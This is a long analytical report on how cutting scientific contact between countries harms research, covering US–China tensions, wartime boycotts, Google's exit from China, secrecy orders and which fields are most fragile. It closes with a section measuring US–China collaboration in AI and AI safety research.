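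The loss per affected scientist was similar in both countries, but more Chinese scientists were exposed because joint papers tend to have more Chinese authors than American ones. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China had US collaborators, while about 99,000 in the United States had Chinese collaborators. Aghion and colleagues conclude that China probably lost more. They also conclude that American researchers do not appear to have suffered, but this contradicts their own discussion, where they accept the findings of Jia and colleagues.

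Estimates of the total loss to Chinese science depend heavily on the method. For the 23,662 researchers in the sample, the loss is 355 top-journal papers a year, about 1% of China's output in such journals. Aghion and colleagues also make a rough calculation for all Chinese researchers, assuming that each lost American co-author reduced output by as much as in the sample. This gives a loss of about 20%, or 12,000 top-journal papers in 2021. The 20% figure is probably too high, because the researchers in the sample depended unusually heavily on Americans.

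Jia and colleagues studied the same question by comparing fields. In fields where American scientists with Chinese partners lost more citations, total American and Chinese output from 2019 to 2021 grew more slowly than output in 48 other countries. An extra 10% loss in citations was associated with about 3% less output in the United States and 5% less in China. Some other difference between fields could explain this correlation.

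None of these totals includes students who never came to the United States or researchers who gave up. China lost mainly some of its best work, while the United States lost people as well. Nobody has found a common unit for adding up these losses. Both countries' losses came from the same broken partnerships, so neither gained what the other lost. If anyone gained, it was probably the other English-speaking countries that took the students.

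### Whether China still needs the link

The estimates for China stop in 2021, and Chinese science has grown a great deal since. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, argue that restricting China's access to American science is losing its effect. They searched earlier papers from around the world for the scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents. In 2000, 1% of the matches were to Chinese papers and 32% to American papers. By 2025, 26% were to Chinese papers and 17% to American ones, and China had been ahead since 2021.

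This count is only descriptive, because a shared phrase doesn't show where an inventor learned the idea, and a country's share rises automatically if it publishes more papers. So Chen and Esposito also traced where each phrase first appeared.

| Phrases in Chinese patents, 2025 | First appeared in a US paper | First appeared in a Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten years old | 12% | 46% |
| More than ten years old | 41% | 3% |

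The figures for newer phrases are the strongest evidence for self-reliance, because they concern where ideas start. But they cover only ideas that reached Chinese patents, so they leave out frontier research that nobody in China has yet turned into an invention. China could therefore be self-reliant in the ideas it already uses and still miss others it would have used.

Wagner, however, finds that the citation impact of purely domestic Chinese papers, adjusted for field and year, rose from 0.85 times the world average in 2018 to about 1.01 times by 2025. Papers with foreign co-authors scored between 1.72 and 1.86 on the same measure from 2018 to 2022, and the gap did not close. The latest figures are provisional because recent papers have had little time to be cited.

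The gap doesn't measure what collaboration adds, because scientists who find foreign partners are often stronger than those who don't, and a paper with authors in two countries has two sets of colleagues likely to cite it. Wagner doesn't estimate a causal effect, and her counts cover all foreign partners, not only Americans. They still show that the number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 between 2018 and 2025. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 23% to 18% because domestic papers grew even faster, but this is often misread as a drop in the number of joint papers.

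The claim that China no longer needs to collaborate with the US is roughly right for its average research output but doubtful for its best work. Causal evidence from Aghion and colleagues supports this, since the losses fell mainly on top researchers and on those whose American partners had led the projects. Aghion and colleagues also find that Chinese authors have led a growing share of joint papers, so a similar break today would probably harm Chinese research less than the 2018 break did.

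The United States also depends on foreign research. Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, traced chains of citations from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to later patents. He found that 56% of the papers in the middle of these chains came from outside the United States. He then simulated a closed border by randomly deleting cross-border citations and reconnecting each chain along the shortest remaining route.

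In the simulation, removing a tenth of cross-border citations slightly increased the number of citation chains ending in US patents, because some that would have ended abroad stayed in the country. Removing half reduced the number by 11%, and complete isolation reduced it by 16%. Complete isolation also halved the number of completed chains to which each US paper contributed. The model cuts the United States off from every other country, not only China, treats every citation as a real dependence, and gives scientists no chance to rediscover at home what they could no longer read from abroad.

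## Losing books, search engines, meetings or colleagues one at a time

Wars and sanctions close several routes of scientific contact at once, so data from the First World War can't show whether late journals or cancelled meetings did more damage. Other economists have studied events that changed one route and left the others mostly open, such as a price cut on books, a hurricane or a colleague's sudden death. Few of these events involved borders, and some made contact easier, but they are still the best evidence on how much each route matters.

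### Cheaper books

In 1942 the US government took over enemy-owned property in the country, including German copyrights, and began giving American publishers six-month licences to reprint German science books. When a licence ran out, the government could license the same book again, so no publisher kept a monopoly. The reprints cost 25% less on average.

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018) measured how much more scientists used the reprinted chemistry and mathematics books. Biasi and Moser compared citations to the same book by authors writing in English, most of whom worked in the United States, with citations by authors writing in other languages. After 1942, English-language citations rose by 80% relative to those in other languages. Some of that rise might only reflect the growth of English-language science, so they also tracked Swiss books on similar topics, which the programme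 didn't cover because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons gave a rise of 67%.

That percentage gain is large, but it started from a low base. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version gives the gain as 0.202 citations per book per year, which implies that a typical book had been getting about one English-language citation every three years.

Library records support the idea that cost had been the obstacle. The reprints reached less affluent institutions, and scientists within 25 miles of a library that held one began to cite the books more than scientists farther away did. US patents that used knowledge from the books rose by 15%. But lending cards show that scientists began borrowing the books only around 1946, and that first loans peaked around 1955, 13 years after the programme began.

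The estimates that rely on price are harder to believe. Biasi and Moser calculate that each 10% cut in price raised citations by 46%. A 25% cut should then have more than doubled citations, but the measured rise was 67%. Refugee scientists in America may also explain some of the rise, because they knew the German books and now published in English. The Swiss comparison removes their influence only if they knew the Swiss books equally well.

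### A missing search engine

Chinese researchers lost access to Google in two steps. In January 2010 the company decided to stop censoring its Chinese search results, and from 30 June that year users in mainland China could no longer reach some of its main services. From 1 June 2014 they could not reach any of them. Scientific papers stayed online throughout, but researchers had lost one way of finding them.

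*Information accessibility and knowledge creation* studies the 2010 withdrawal by comparing 1,141 economists in mainland China with 1,004 in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It reports that the mainland economists published 28% fewer papers after the withdrawal than they otherwise would have, with credit for each paper divided among its co-authors, and received 30% fewer citations. Output fell by 39.5% among the quarter whose earlier papers had the most citations and by 20% among the least cited quarter.

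The 28% estimate is probably too high. Economists in Russia lost far more than a search engine after the invasion of Ukraine, yet their output of journal papers fell by only a third as much. Google had only 40% of the Chinese search market in late 2009, and after it left, visits from Google to one large publisher's website fell by about 30%, which means many researchers could still reach it that way. The fall in output in China also began in 2011, sooner than one would expect in a field with slow peer review, and then faded. The researchers suggest that economists were late in revising papers already under review. That is plausible, but it is different from losing touch with the research frontier, which is the danger they warn about.

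The study also kept only economists who had published both before and after 2010, which removed 39,508 authors. It therefore leaves out anyone who stopped publishing and anyone who entered the profession later.

*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) studies China's complete block of Google in 2014 by comparing US patents by inventors in China with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, the Chinese inventors drew on a narrower range of technologies and ideas, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000. The size of this effect is more believable, but the estimate covers only inventors who had kept using Google after 2010. Any other change after mid-2014 that affected inventors in China but not those in the comparison group would also distort it.

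Both studies found that personal contacts reduced the loss. Two-thirds of the mainland economists had foreign co-authors, and their output fell by 20%, so the remaining third must have lost considerably more than the average of 28%. Inventors with more collaborators also lost less. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that innovation fell among Chinese companies that relied on foreign knowledge, and fell further among those with few other sources of foreign information.

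The result for economists is the weakest of these, because the study counted foreign co-authors over the whole period. An economist who did well after 2010 had more chances to find a foreign co-author and so be placed in the less affected group.

### A cancelled conference

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already complete, so there is a full list of the papers that nobody got to present.

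*The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) uses as its comparison group the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar conference that is held every spring and was not cancelled. It covers 29,142 papers from both conferences between 2009 and 2012 and compares how the 2012 papers did with those of earlier years. Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. The cancellation lowered that share by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, so about 20% would have been cited if the meeting had gone ahead.

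A conference can help a paper by bringing it to people's attention or by giving its author comments and a reason to finish it. De Leon and McQuillin tried to separate these effects by looking at who cited the papers. Authors with few publications lost citations mainly from people who had not been on the programme, which suggests that the meeting would have improved their papers or moved them further along. The 2012 papers were also less likely to appear online at all. Well-established authors lost citations from the few people who would have sat in the same session. The meeting seems to work as advertising for these authors, even though anyone could have found their papers online and the association had mailed printed programmes to all participants.

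The evidence is weaker for influential papers. After four years, the estimated loss was statistically significant for papers with at least one or two citations but not for those with at least five or ten. The loss was also not significant when de Leon and McQuillin restricted the sample to closely matched papers, although the estimate was nearly as large, at 4.7 points. The study also relies on a single hurricane that affected all the 2012 papers, so anything else unusual about that year's programme would look like an effect of the cancellation.

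Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the same event to study collaboration. The cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write a later paper with somebody else on the programme. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624. It also reports that the largest losses were among people who worked on closely related topics at distant universities. New partnerships also formed more often within groups of people who already knew each other.

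However, participants did not go on to write fewer papers overall, even after adjusting for quality. They worked alone or found other partners. This is unsurprising for one missed meeting, since political scientists had many other chances to meet that year. The boycott after 1918 closed most international meetings for years, and the New Orleans data do not show whether people would still have found substitutes then.

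### Cheaper flights

The cost of travel affects collaboration in ordinary times too. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) studied chemists at either end of new routes that the low-cost carrier Southwest Airlines opened between 1993 and 2012. Collaboration between the chemists rose by about 50%, according to NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), with estimates ranging from 30% to 110%. The chemists also took on more novel and better projects, and more that relied on specialised equipment.

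Airlines choose their routes, so Southwest may have connected cities whose universities were growing anyway, and collaboration would then have risen without the new flights. The 50% rise also refers only to joint work between pairs of chemists. A chemist who starts working with somebody in another city may drop a partner closer to home, so the rise doesn't mean that chemistry as a whole gained much.

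Cheap flights made a large difference even though email was spreading for most of this period. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that distance still holds back co-authorship.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, most of them because they were Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare how much science depends on people and on facilities. The dismissals and the bombing each hit some departments harder than others, so Waldinger could compare departments that lost more with those that lost less.

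Waldinger found that a department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations when it lost 10% of its scientists, and the decline persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissals of star scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal.

The larger figure includes the papers a department loses when a tenth of its scientists leave, so it should not be used as an estimate of what isolation does. Isolation cuts the links between scientists but leaves them all in their jobs. Other work by Waldinger is closer to that situation. According to an account of his research by the data company Clarivate, a 2012 study found that established scientists who lost colleagues at their own university published about as much as before. Younger scientists, whom he had studied in 2010 using mathematicians, fared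 worse. Much of the lasting damage to departments therefore probably came from the loss of the scientists themselves and the harm to the next generation, and less from established scientists having no colleagues nearby to talk to.

Losing equipment can still do lasting harm, despite the quick recovery from bombing. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* examines explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. Those who lost equipment and materials that they had built up over years for a particular purpose produced substantially less for a long time. A researcher's own collection of samples is harder to replace than a lecture hall because no supplier sells it.

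### The death of a co-author

Losing a colleague in another city is closer to what happens when a border closes. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent academics who died early. Because the deaths were unexpected, the co-authors could not react in advance. Their quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% relative to that of co-authors of similar academics who lived, and it did not recover.

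Co-authors whose research was closest to the star's lost the most. Working in the same place or having close social ties mattered less, which suggests that the star was mainly a source of ideas.

But a star's death also removes someone who writes recommendations, shares grants and helps colleagues find opportunities, and the estimate can't fully separate the loss of this help from the loss of ideas. The sample contains only stars, so losing an ordinary co-author probably does less harm. Death is also permanent, whereas a scientist behind a closed border may still answer an email or publish a paper that former partners can read. Even so, the estimate is close to the 6% fall in citations that Aghion and colleagues measured among Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors. The two studies measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but neither suggests that losing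 a typical foreign partner would halve someone's output.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

In all these cases outsiders could still learn that a finding existed. Secrecy prevents this, whether a government imposes it or, as with some results at AI companies, the owner chooses it.

During the Second World War the US patent office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret. The order suspended the patent application, and anyone who disclosed the invention risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders, one for roughly every 25 applications. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

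Officials chose the most important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look beneficial. After the war, later patents cited the secret inventions about one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared inventions by how long they had been kept secret. The secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed hidden for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. His comparison group included 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

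Among companies that did no research for the government, the long-hidden inventions from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than the open ones ever to be cited. The briefly hidden inventions from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited than the open ones, as one would expect of important work. From the difference between these results, Gross estimates that the longer secrecy lowered an invention's chance of ever being cited by about 13 points.

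After 1945, patents from three or four years after an invention were less likely to cite it if it had been secret for longer, but the difference faded among later patents. Inventors did eventually find the secret work, but in the meantime they had not made the inventions that would have built on it.

Gross also traced words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, these words were no more common in other patents or in books than words that first appeared in the titles of open patents, and then their use jumped. Secrecy had therefore kept the technology hidden. Companies with a high share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect was still visible in 1956–1960. It was strongest among small firms without government research contracts.

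Gross detected no loss of citations for the companies that did have such contracts. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so their work may have kept circulating among the people most likely to use it. They also differed from the other companies in having the government as a customer, which could explain the result instead.

The main weakness is that the result appears only after dividing the companies this way. Across all patents, Gross found no significant difference between long and short secrecy. Secrecy orders also withheld patent rights, so firms may have abandoned a field because they could no longer profit from it rather than because they lacked information. The patent office printed citations only from 1947, and its examiners chose most of them, so a citation is better evidence that two inventions were related than that one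 inventor had learned from the other.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Event | Estimated effect | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Cheaper German books (Biasi and Moser) | +67% | English-language citations per book |
| Reading | Google's withdrawal, 2010 (*Information accessibility and knowledge creation*) | −28% | papers per economist |
| Reading | Google blocked, 2014 (Zheng and Wang) | −8% | economic value of inventions |
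| Meeting | Cancelled conference (de Leon and McQuillin) | −5.7 points | chance that a paper gets cited within four years |
| Meeting | Cancelled conference (Campos and colleagues) | −16% | chance of later writing with another participant |
| Meeting | Cheaper flights (Catalini and colleagues) | about +50% | collaborations between newly connected chemists |
| Colleagues | Dismissal of 10% of scientists (Waldinger) | −0.2 standard deviations | output of a department |
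| Colleagues | Death of a star co-author (Azoulay and colleagues) | −5% to −8% | quality-adjusted papers per co-author |
| Secrecy | Long instead of short secrecy (Gross) | about −13 points | chance that a patent ever gets cited |

The routes can't be ranked by the size of these numbers because the units differ. A 67% rise in citations to an obscure book may matter less than a 5% fall in the output of a productive scientist. The events also differ in size. One cancelled meeting is a small part of a year's contact, while a dismissal or a death is permanent. Gains and losses can also arrive at different speeds. The German books took more than a decade to have their full effect, whereas losing Google seems to have affected economists within a year.

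A few comparisons are safer because both results come from the same study. Losing people did four times as much damage to German departments as losing the same share of their facilities, and the damage lasted longer. The cancelled conference changed whom political scientists wrote with but not how much they wrote, so a count of their papers would have missed the effect.

Even if the estimates shared a common unit, the routes would have no fixed ranking, because the value of each depends on which others are open. Chinese inventors and companies coped better without Google when they had collaborators or other foreign sources. Each estimate in the table comes from a setting where most alternatives remained, so the sum of the estimates would probably understate the harm when a war or a government closes every route at once.

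## Which fields were most fragile

A field's fragility is the share of its output or impact that it loses when it is isolated, divided by the share of its foreign contact that it loses. Suppose a boycott cuts chemists off from 60% of their foreign contacts and their output falls by 30%, while mathematicians lose 10% of their contacts and 10% of their output. Chemistry has the larger decline, but mathematics is twice as fragile because it loses 1% of its output for each 1% of contact lost, while chemistry loses 0.5%.

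No study ranks all fields by fragility on a single scale. Aghion and colleagues came closest, in a study of Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors. The scientists' top-journal papers fell about four times as much as the lost American share would predict, and the ratio was similar for all papers (3.7) and for citations (3.4). These ratios measure fragility fairly directly, but they cover all fields together. The evidence on separate fields can identify risk factors, but it can't rank the fields.

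### Why the largest declines mislead

The losses that Iaria and colleagues estimated after 1914 can't show whether physics or biochemistry was more fragile, in the sense of losing more for the same loss of contact. They estimated losses of 55% for Italian physicists and 33% for American biochemists, but both figures come from one coefficient, which assumes that every field loses the same amount for each unit of reliance on the other bloc's best work. The figure for Italian physicists is larger partly because they relied more on that work.

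The US–China evidence has a similar problem. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, the working-paper version of the study of American life scientists with Chinese co-authors, estimated the loss of citations separately for each field. They then compared the losses with two features of the field: the share of papers with NIH funding and the share that American and Chinese scientists had written together. The shares vary widely, as a few of their 51 fields show:

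| Field | Papers with NIH funding | Papers with US and Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry and cell biology | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Public health | 30.2% | 2.5% |
| Clinical sciences | 17.9% | 2.2% |
| Chemical sciences | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| Information and computing sciences | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| Materials engineering | 3.2% | 18.2% |

These shares are for papers by life scientists, so the computing row covers computing work by biomedical researchers, not computer science as a whole.

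The fall in citations was 2.7 points larger in fields where the NIH share was 14 percentage points higher, and 6 points larger in fields where the share of US–China papers was only 4 points higher. Jia and colleagues estimated the second relationship more precisely. The two relationships are probably distinct, because many of the fields with the most Chinese co-authorship had little NIH funding. The interviews also suggest that NIH money mattered less by itself. Scientists in public health and clinical research, which had NIH funding but few Chinese partners, felt much less pressure to end collaborations than those in chemistry and biology.

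Neither pattern shows that some fields were more fragile than others. A scientist needed only one paper with a Chinese co-author to count as affected, and an affected materials engineer had probably written more such papers than an affected paediatrician. Scientists with more joint papers lost more citations, about a further 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in joint papers. The 6-point difference may therefore reflect how much contact each field had to lose. The NIH pattern may reflect pressure, because the NIH was running the investigations and its grantees had the most reason to worry. The same scientists' biomedical papers lost 10% of their citations, compared with 6–7% for their other papers, which is consistent with that explanation.

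### Reliance on the foreign frontier

The First World War provides the best evidence that reliance on foreign frontier research makes a field vulnerable. It also shows that a whole science is the wrong unit for measuring this. American biochemists and biologists both used a lot of foreign work, but from different places:

| Frontier references before the war | The other bloc | Friendly countries | Home |
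|---|---|---|---|
| American biochemists | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| American biologists | 6% | 27% | 67% |

The biochemists cited foreign research only somewhat more than the biologists did (44% of references, compared with 33%), but most of the foreign work they cited was German. Biochemistry was a young science in Germany, where Carl Neuberg had coined its name in 1903, and it was not yet well established in Britain or the United States. The biologists relied mainly on Britain, which stayed on the same side. After 1914, American fields that had relied on friendly countries kept improving, though a little more slowly, while output fell sharply in those that had relied on the other bloc.

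A field's reliance on foreign research also varied by country. British chemists, for example, relied on it more than American chemists did. The link between reliance and loss held when Iaria and colleagues compared the same field across countries within one bloc, so the risk to a field such as chemistry or physics differed by country.

The overall result holds without chemists, who did the most weapons research. When Iaria and colleagues removed them, the sample shrank by about 1,100 scientists, and the coefficient for reliance on the other bloc's top 1% of research moved only from −1.67 to −1.72. Because this check excludes chemists, it can't show whether chemistry itself was fragile.

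Reliance on foreign reading did much less harm in the recent US–China case. Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss of output by 2019 among scientists in China who had cited unusually many American papers for their field, so the reliance explanation fails in this setting. Their main estimate doesn't show which fields did worse, because it pools the fields and measures reliance relative to each scientist's own field.

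The difference is probably due to how much contact was lost. During the war, German journals reached Harvard more than a year late, whereas after 2016 Chinese scientists could still download American papers and cited them only a little less. So relying on foreign frontier research seems dangerous mainly when a break stops people from finding or reading the work, though the two episodes differ in many other ways.

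### Few substitute partners

Aghion and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of fields. They repeated their analysis of Chinese scientists for each of 16 fields in the physical, life and health sciences. The number of papers fell most in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering. The number of papers in top journals fell in most fields, with larger losses in physics, chemistry, biochemistry and pharmaceuticals. Medicine was barely affected. The 16 fields included computer science and mathematics, but Aghion and colleagues do not single them out for large losses.

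They then ranked the fields by American dominance, measured as the American share of citations to papers in a field's top 5% of journals. The more dominant the United States was in a field, the more papers Chinese scientists lost, both in total and in top journals. They argue that a Chinese scientist who loses an American partner in such a field has few equally good replacements. This agrees with their finding that the affected scientists found new co-authors, but weaker ones on average.

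This is good evidence for the substitutes explanation, but the same data would also fit the reliance explanation, because Chinese scientists rely on American frontier research in fields that Americans dominate. The estimates for single fields are also noisier than the average, especially in the life sciences, where Covid disrupted publishing.

The small loss in medicine may be weak evidence about the field's fragility. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the pandemic encouraged US–Chinese collaboration more in the life sciences than in the natural sciences. If so, medical researchers in China kept more of their American contacts and may have lost little because they were less isolated.

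American scientists also had trouble replacing partners, and domestic colleagues could make up for some of the lost papers but less of the lost impact. In Jia and colleagues' data, the affected scientists published about 6% fewer papers with Chinese co-authors and about 1% more with only American ones, while citations to those all-American papers fell by about 3%.

Having few substitutes can also protect a field, because it gives both sides a reason to keep the connection. Zhang and colleagues suggested this about Russia's part in the International Space Station. Such a field would suffer badly from a complete break but may be less likely to experience one.

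### A few leading people

Isolation hurts the most productive scientists most. This was true in the First World War, and Aghion and colleagues found the same in China, where the number of papers fell by 7% among the most-cited third of scientists, by 4% among the middle third, and not significantly among the rest. In every field with a significant loss, the better-cited half of the scientists accounted for it.

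These studies compared scientists, not concentrated fields with more evenly spread ones, so they don't show whether a field is more fragile when a handful of people produce most of its best work, though that's plausible. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese scientists lost most when their American co-authors had led the projects, but this result doesn't extend to mathematics, computer science or physics. The study judged leadership by the order of authors' names and left out those fields because they often list authors alphabetically.

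Soviet mathematics shows how much a subfield can depend on a few people. Borjas and Doran found that the two most popular subfields in the Soviet Union were partial and ordinary differential equations, with 17.8% of Soviet papers between them, while the top two in the United States were statistics and operations research, with 15.6% of American papers. They trace much of the difference to individual founders such as Kolmogorov and Arnold in Moscow. Arnold solved one of David Hilbert's famous problems and started a new subject, symplectic topology, and Soviet mathematicians were still publishing heavily in related subjects in the 1980s.

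In the 1950s, John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard developed key ideas about the topology of manifolds, and their students built a large body of work on them. Soviet mathematicians had no one in that role and never produced anything comparable. Soviet algebraic geometry was weaker still. In 1961 an American panel reported that no significant contribution to the subject had ever come from the Soviet Union, and the gap was still visible in the 1980s.

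Separation may have made such gaps last longer, because a Soviet student who wanted to learn algebraic geometry could not easily reach the people who knew it. But countries in close contact specialise too, and Borjas and Doran don't estimate how much of the difference came from isolation. The two countries also didn't differ in every subject. Quantum theory was the third most popular subfield in both, with 6.8% of Soviet papers and 5.9% of American ones. The Soviet case is evidence that a closed bloc can go without a subject for decades if no founder happens to work there, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the loss.

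### Shared machines and materials

Particle physics should be the clearest case of a field that needs foreign equipment. Zhang and colleagues reported that Russia fell to 16th place among countries publishing with CERN, which shows that joint work shrank. The ranking doesn't show how much less physics the Russians did, or whether they moved to other experiments.

Sánchez Bachiller estimated that Russian economists' journal papers fell by 9.4%, which shows that a field can suffer without losing any equipment. There is no matching estimate for Russian physicists, so we can't say how much worse the loss of a machine would be.

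Other evidence that equipment matters is indirect, such as the American life scientists who had depended on laboratories in China and the lasting harm from fires that destroyed specialised equipment. Makkonen and Mitze studied Russia and the EU after 2014 and found clearer losses in technology and the physical sciences than in the social sciences. Their results are harder to interpret because the sanctions targeted goods with military uses, so governments had put more pressure on the fields that lost more.

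Borjas and Doran note that Soviet mathematicians did relatively little in computer science and related subjects, and that the state gave limited funding to fields that needed experiments or equipment. The lack of money could have produced this pattern even with an open border.

Equipment needs also don't neatly predict the Chinese results. Materials science depends on instruments and samples and lost heavily, but medicine needs plenty of both and lost little. Aghion and colleagues didn't measure how much equipment each field shared across the border, so they can't tell whether equipment explains the difference.

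### The cases side by side

The losses below use different units and comparison groups, so the order of the rows is not a ranking.

| Field | Event | Measured loss | Likely reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry in the United States | First World War and boycott | 33% fewer papers than American biology | Reliance on German frontier research | Iaria and colleagues |
| Physics in Italy | First World War and boycott | 55% fewer papers than a field relying only on home research | Reliance on the other bloc's frontier research | Iaria and colleagues |
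| Subfields of American life science with more Chinese co-authorship | US–China tensions | 6 points more citations lost for each 4 points of extra co-authorship | More contact to lose | Jia and colleagues |
| Materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering in China | US–China tensions | Largest falls in papers among 16 fields | American dominance and few substitute partners | Aghion and colleagues |
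| Medicine in China | US–China tensions | Very little | Possibly a smaller break, because of Covid | Aghion and colleagues |
| Algebraic geometry in the Soviet Union | Decades of separation | Not measured; still weak in the 1980s | No founding school | Borjas and Doran |
| Economics in Russia | Invasion of Ukraine | 9.4% fewer journal papers | Difficulty publishing in international journals | Sánchez Bachiller |
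| Particle physics in Russia | Invasion of Ukraine | Output not measured; fall to 16th place among CERN partners | Dependence on one laboratory | Zhang and colleagues |

Reliance on foreign frontier research is the best-supported explanation for a field's fragility when a break stops the flow of papers. When papers still arrive but colleagues don't, the best-supported explanation is a lack of substitutes. Dependence on leading people is a well-established source of fragility for individual scientists, but less so for whole fields. Dependence on shared equipment is a plausible source too, but its effect has been measured the least.

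The factors also overlap. Materials science in China combined American dominance, a large amount of joint work and a need for specialised instruments, so its heavy loss can't be attributed to any one of them. Separating their effects would require field-by-field versions of the ratio that Aghion and colleagues calculated for all fields together.

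## How AI safety research crosses the US–China border today

The harm a harder border would do to AI safety research depends on how much researchers in the United States and China still rely on one another. Joint papers are the easiest link to count, but they may not be the most important. Researchers also meet at the same conferences, work in each other's countries and run each other's models.

### Joint papers in AI as a whole

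American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) puts the total at more than 46,000 in ten years, using data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Two countries that publish so much would share many papers even if they had no special interest in each other, so the total alone doesn't show a close partnership.

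Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tested whether the US and China collaborate more or less than their size predicts. Their data on France show why size matters. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but the 52 papers were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were only 5% of Italy's.

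They collected nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year they built one network of countries that wrote papers together and another of countries that cited each other. They then generated random networks in which every country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total of joint papers or citations, while chance decided how much it shared with each partner. For joint papers, the score for a pair of countries is:

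z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A score of 0 means that two countries work together about as much as their totals predict, and Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its score is above 2. In 2017–2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. Their joint papers and mutual citations had increased since 2000, but both fell further and further short of what the random networks predicted.

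Political tension can't explain all of this, because the gap was already widening in the 2000s, and Flynn and colleagues date the tensions from 2016. The most productive countries also drifted apart in general. By the same measure, Britain, Germany, France and Italy moved away from one another, which is not attributed to a trade war. Researchers in a large scientific community can find plenty of partners at home, which may account for much of the pattern. The score also measures how unlikely a shortfall would be by chance, not how many papers are missing.

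Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe 2017–2021 as a period of peak collaboration under growing strain, and 2022–2025 as one of "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), lead author Marina Zhang found that the US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Aghion and colleagues and Jia and colleagues saw damage appear in other sciences at about the same time. But the pandemic began the next year, and counts of papers can't separate its effects from those of US–China tensions.

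Some researchers describe a sharper break than the paper counts show. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. He was speaking only from personal observation, but papers often appear a year or more after the work begins, so he may be noticing a decline that does not yet appear in the databases.

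Other countries could carry findings between the United States and China if direct contact shrank. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had moved closer to both. Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China, while Singapore, South Korea, India, Poland and Taiwan had moved towards China and away from the United States. Singapore gave its name to the consensus on safety research priorities, but a country can host such talks without writing many papers with both sides, and Singapore's researchers may be a weaker link to America than its diplomacy suggests.

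### Joint papers on safety

In the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of English-language articles on AI safety, the United States and China are far ahead, and no other country has more than 5% of the total.

| Safety articles, 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Share of all safety articles | 21% | 12% |
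| Share of the most cited safety articles | 30% | 16% |
| Average citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |

An article with authors in both countries counts in both columns. Part of the gap in average citations is probably because China's output grew much faster, so more of its articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. The leading Chinese institutions already rank near the top. Tsinghua University published 588 safety articles, second to Carnegie Mellon University's 646, and published more of the most cited ones than any other institution.

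China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers since it overtook Britain in 2017 (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). However, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and most American safety researchers would lose no co-author if joint projects with China ended.

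Chinese researchers would probably lose more, since joint papers make up a larger share of their smaller total. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of the articles in the table had authors in both countries, they would be 8.5% of the American articles and 14.8% of the Chinese ones.

A narrower definition of safety gives a much smaller and younger field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to search 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and found 2,182. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 761 papers (35%). That count excludes work on explaining narrower models, which Silva put in a different category.

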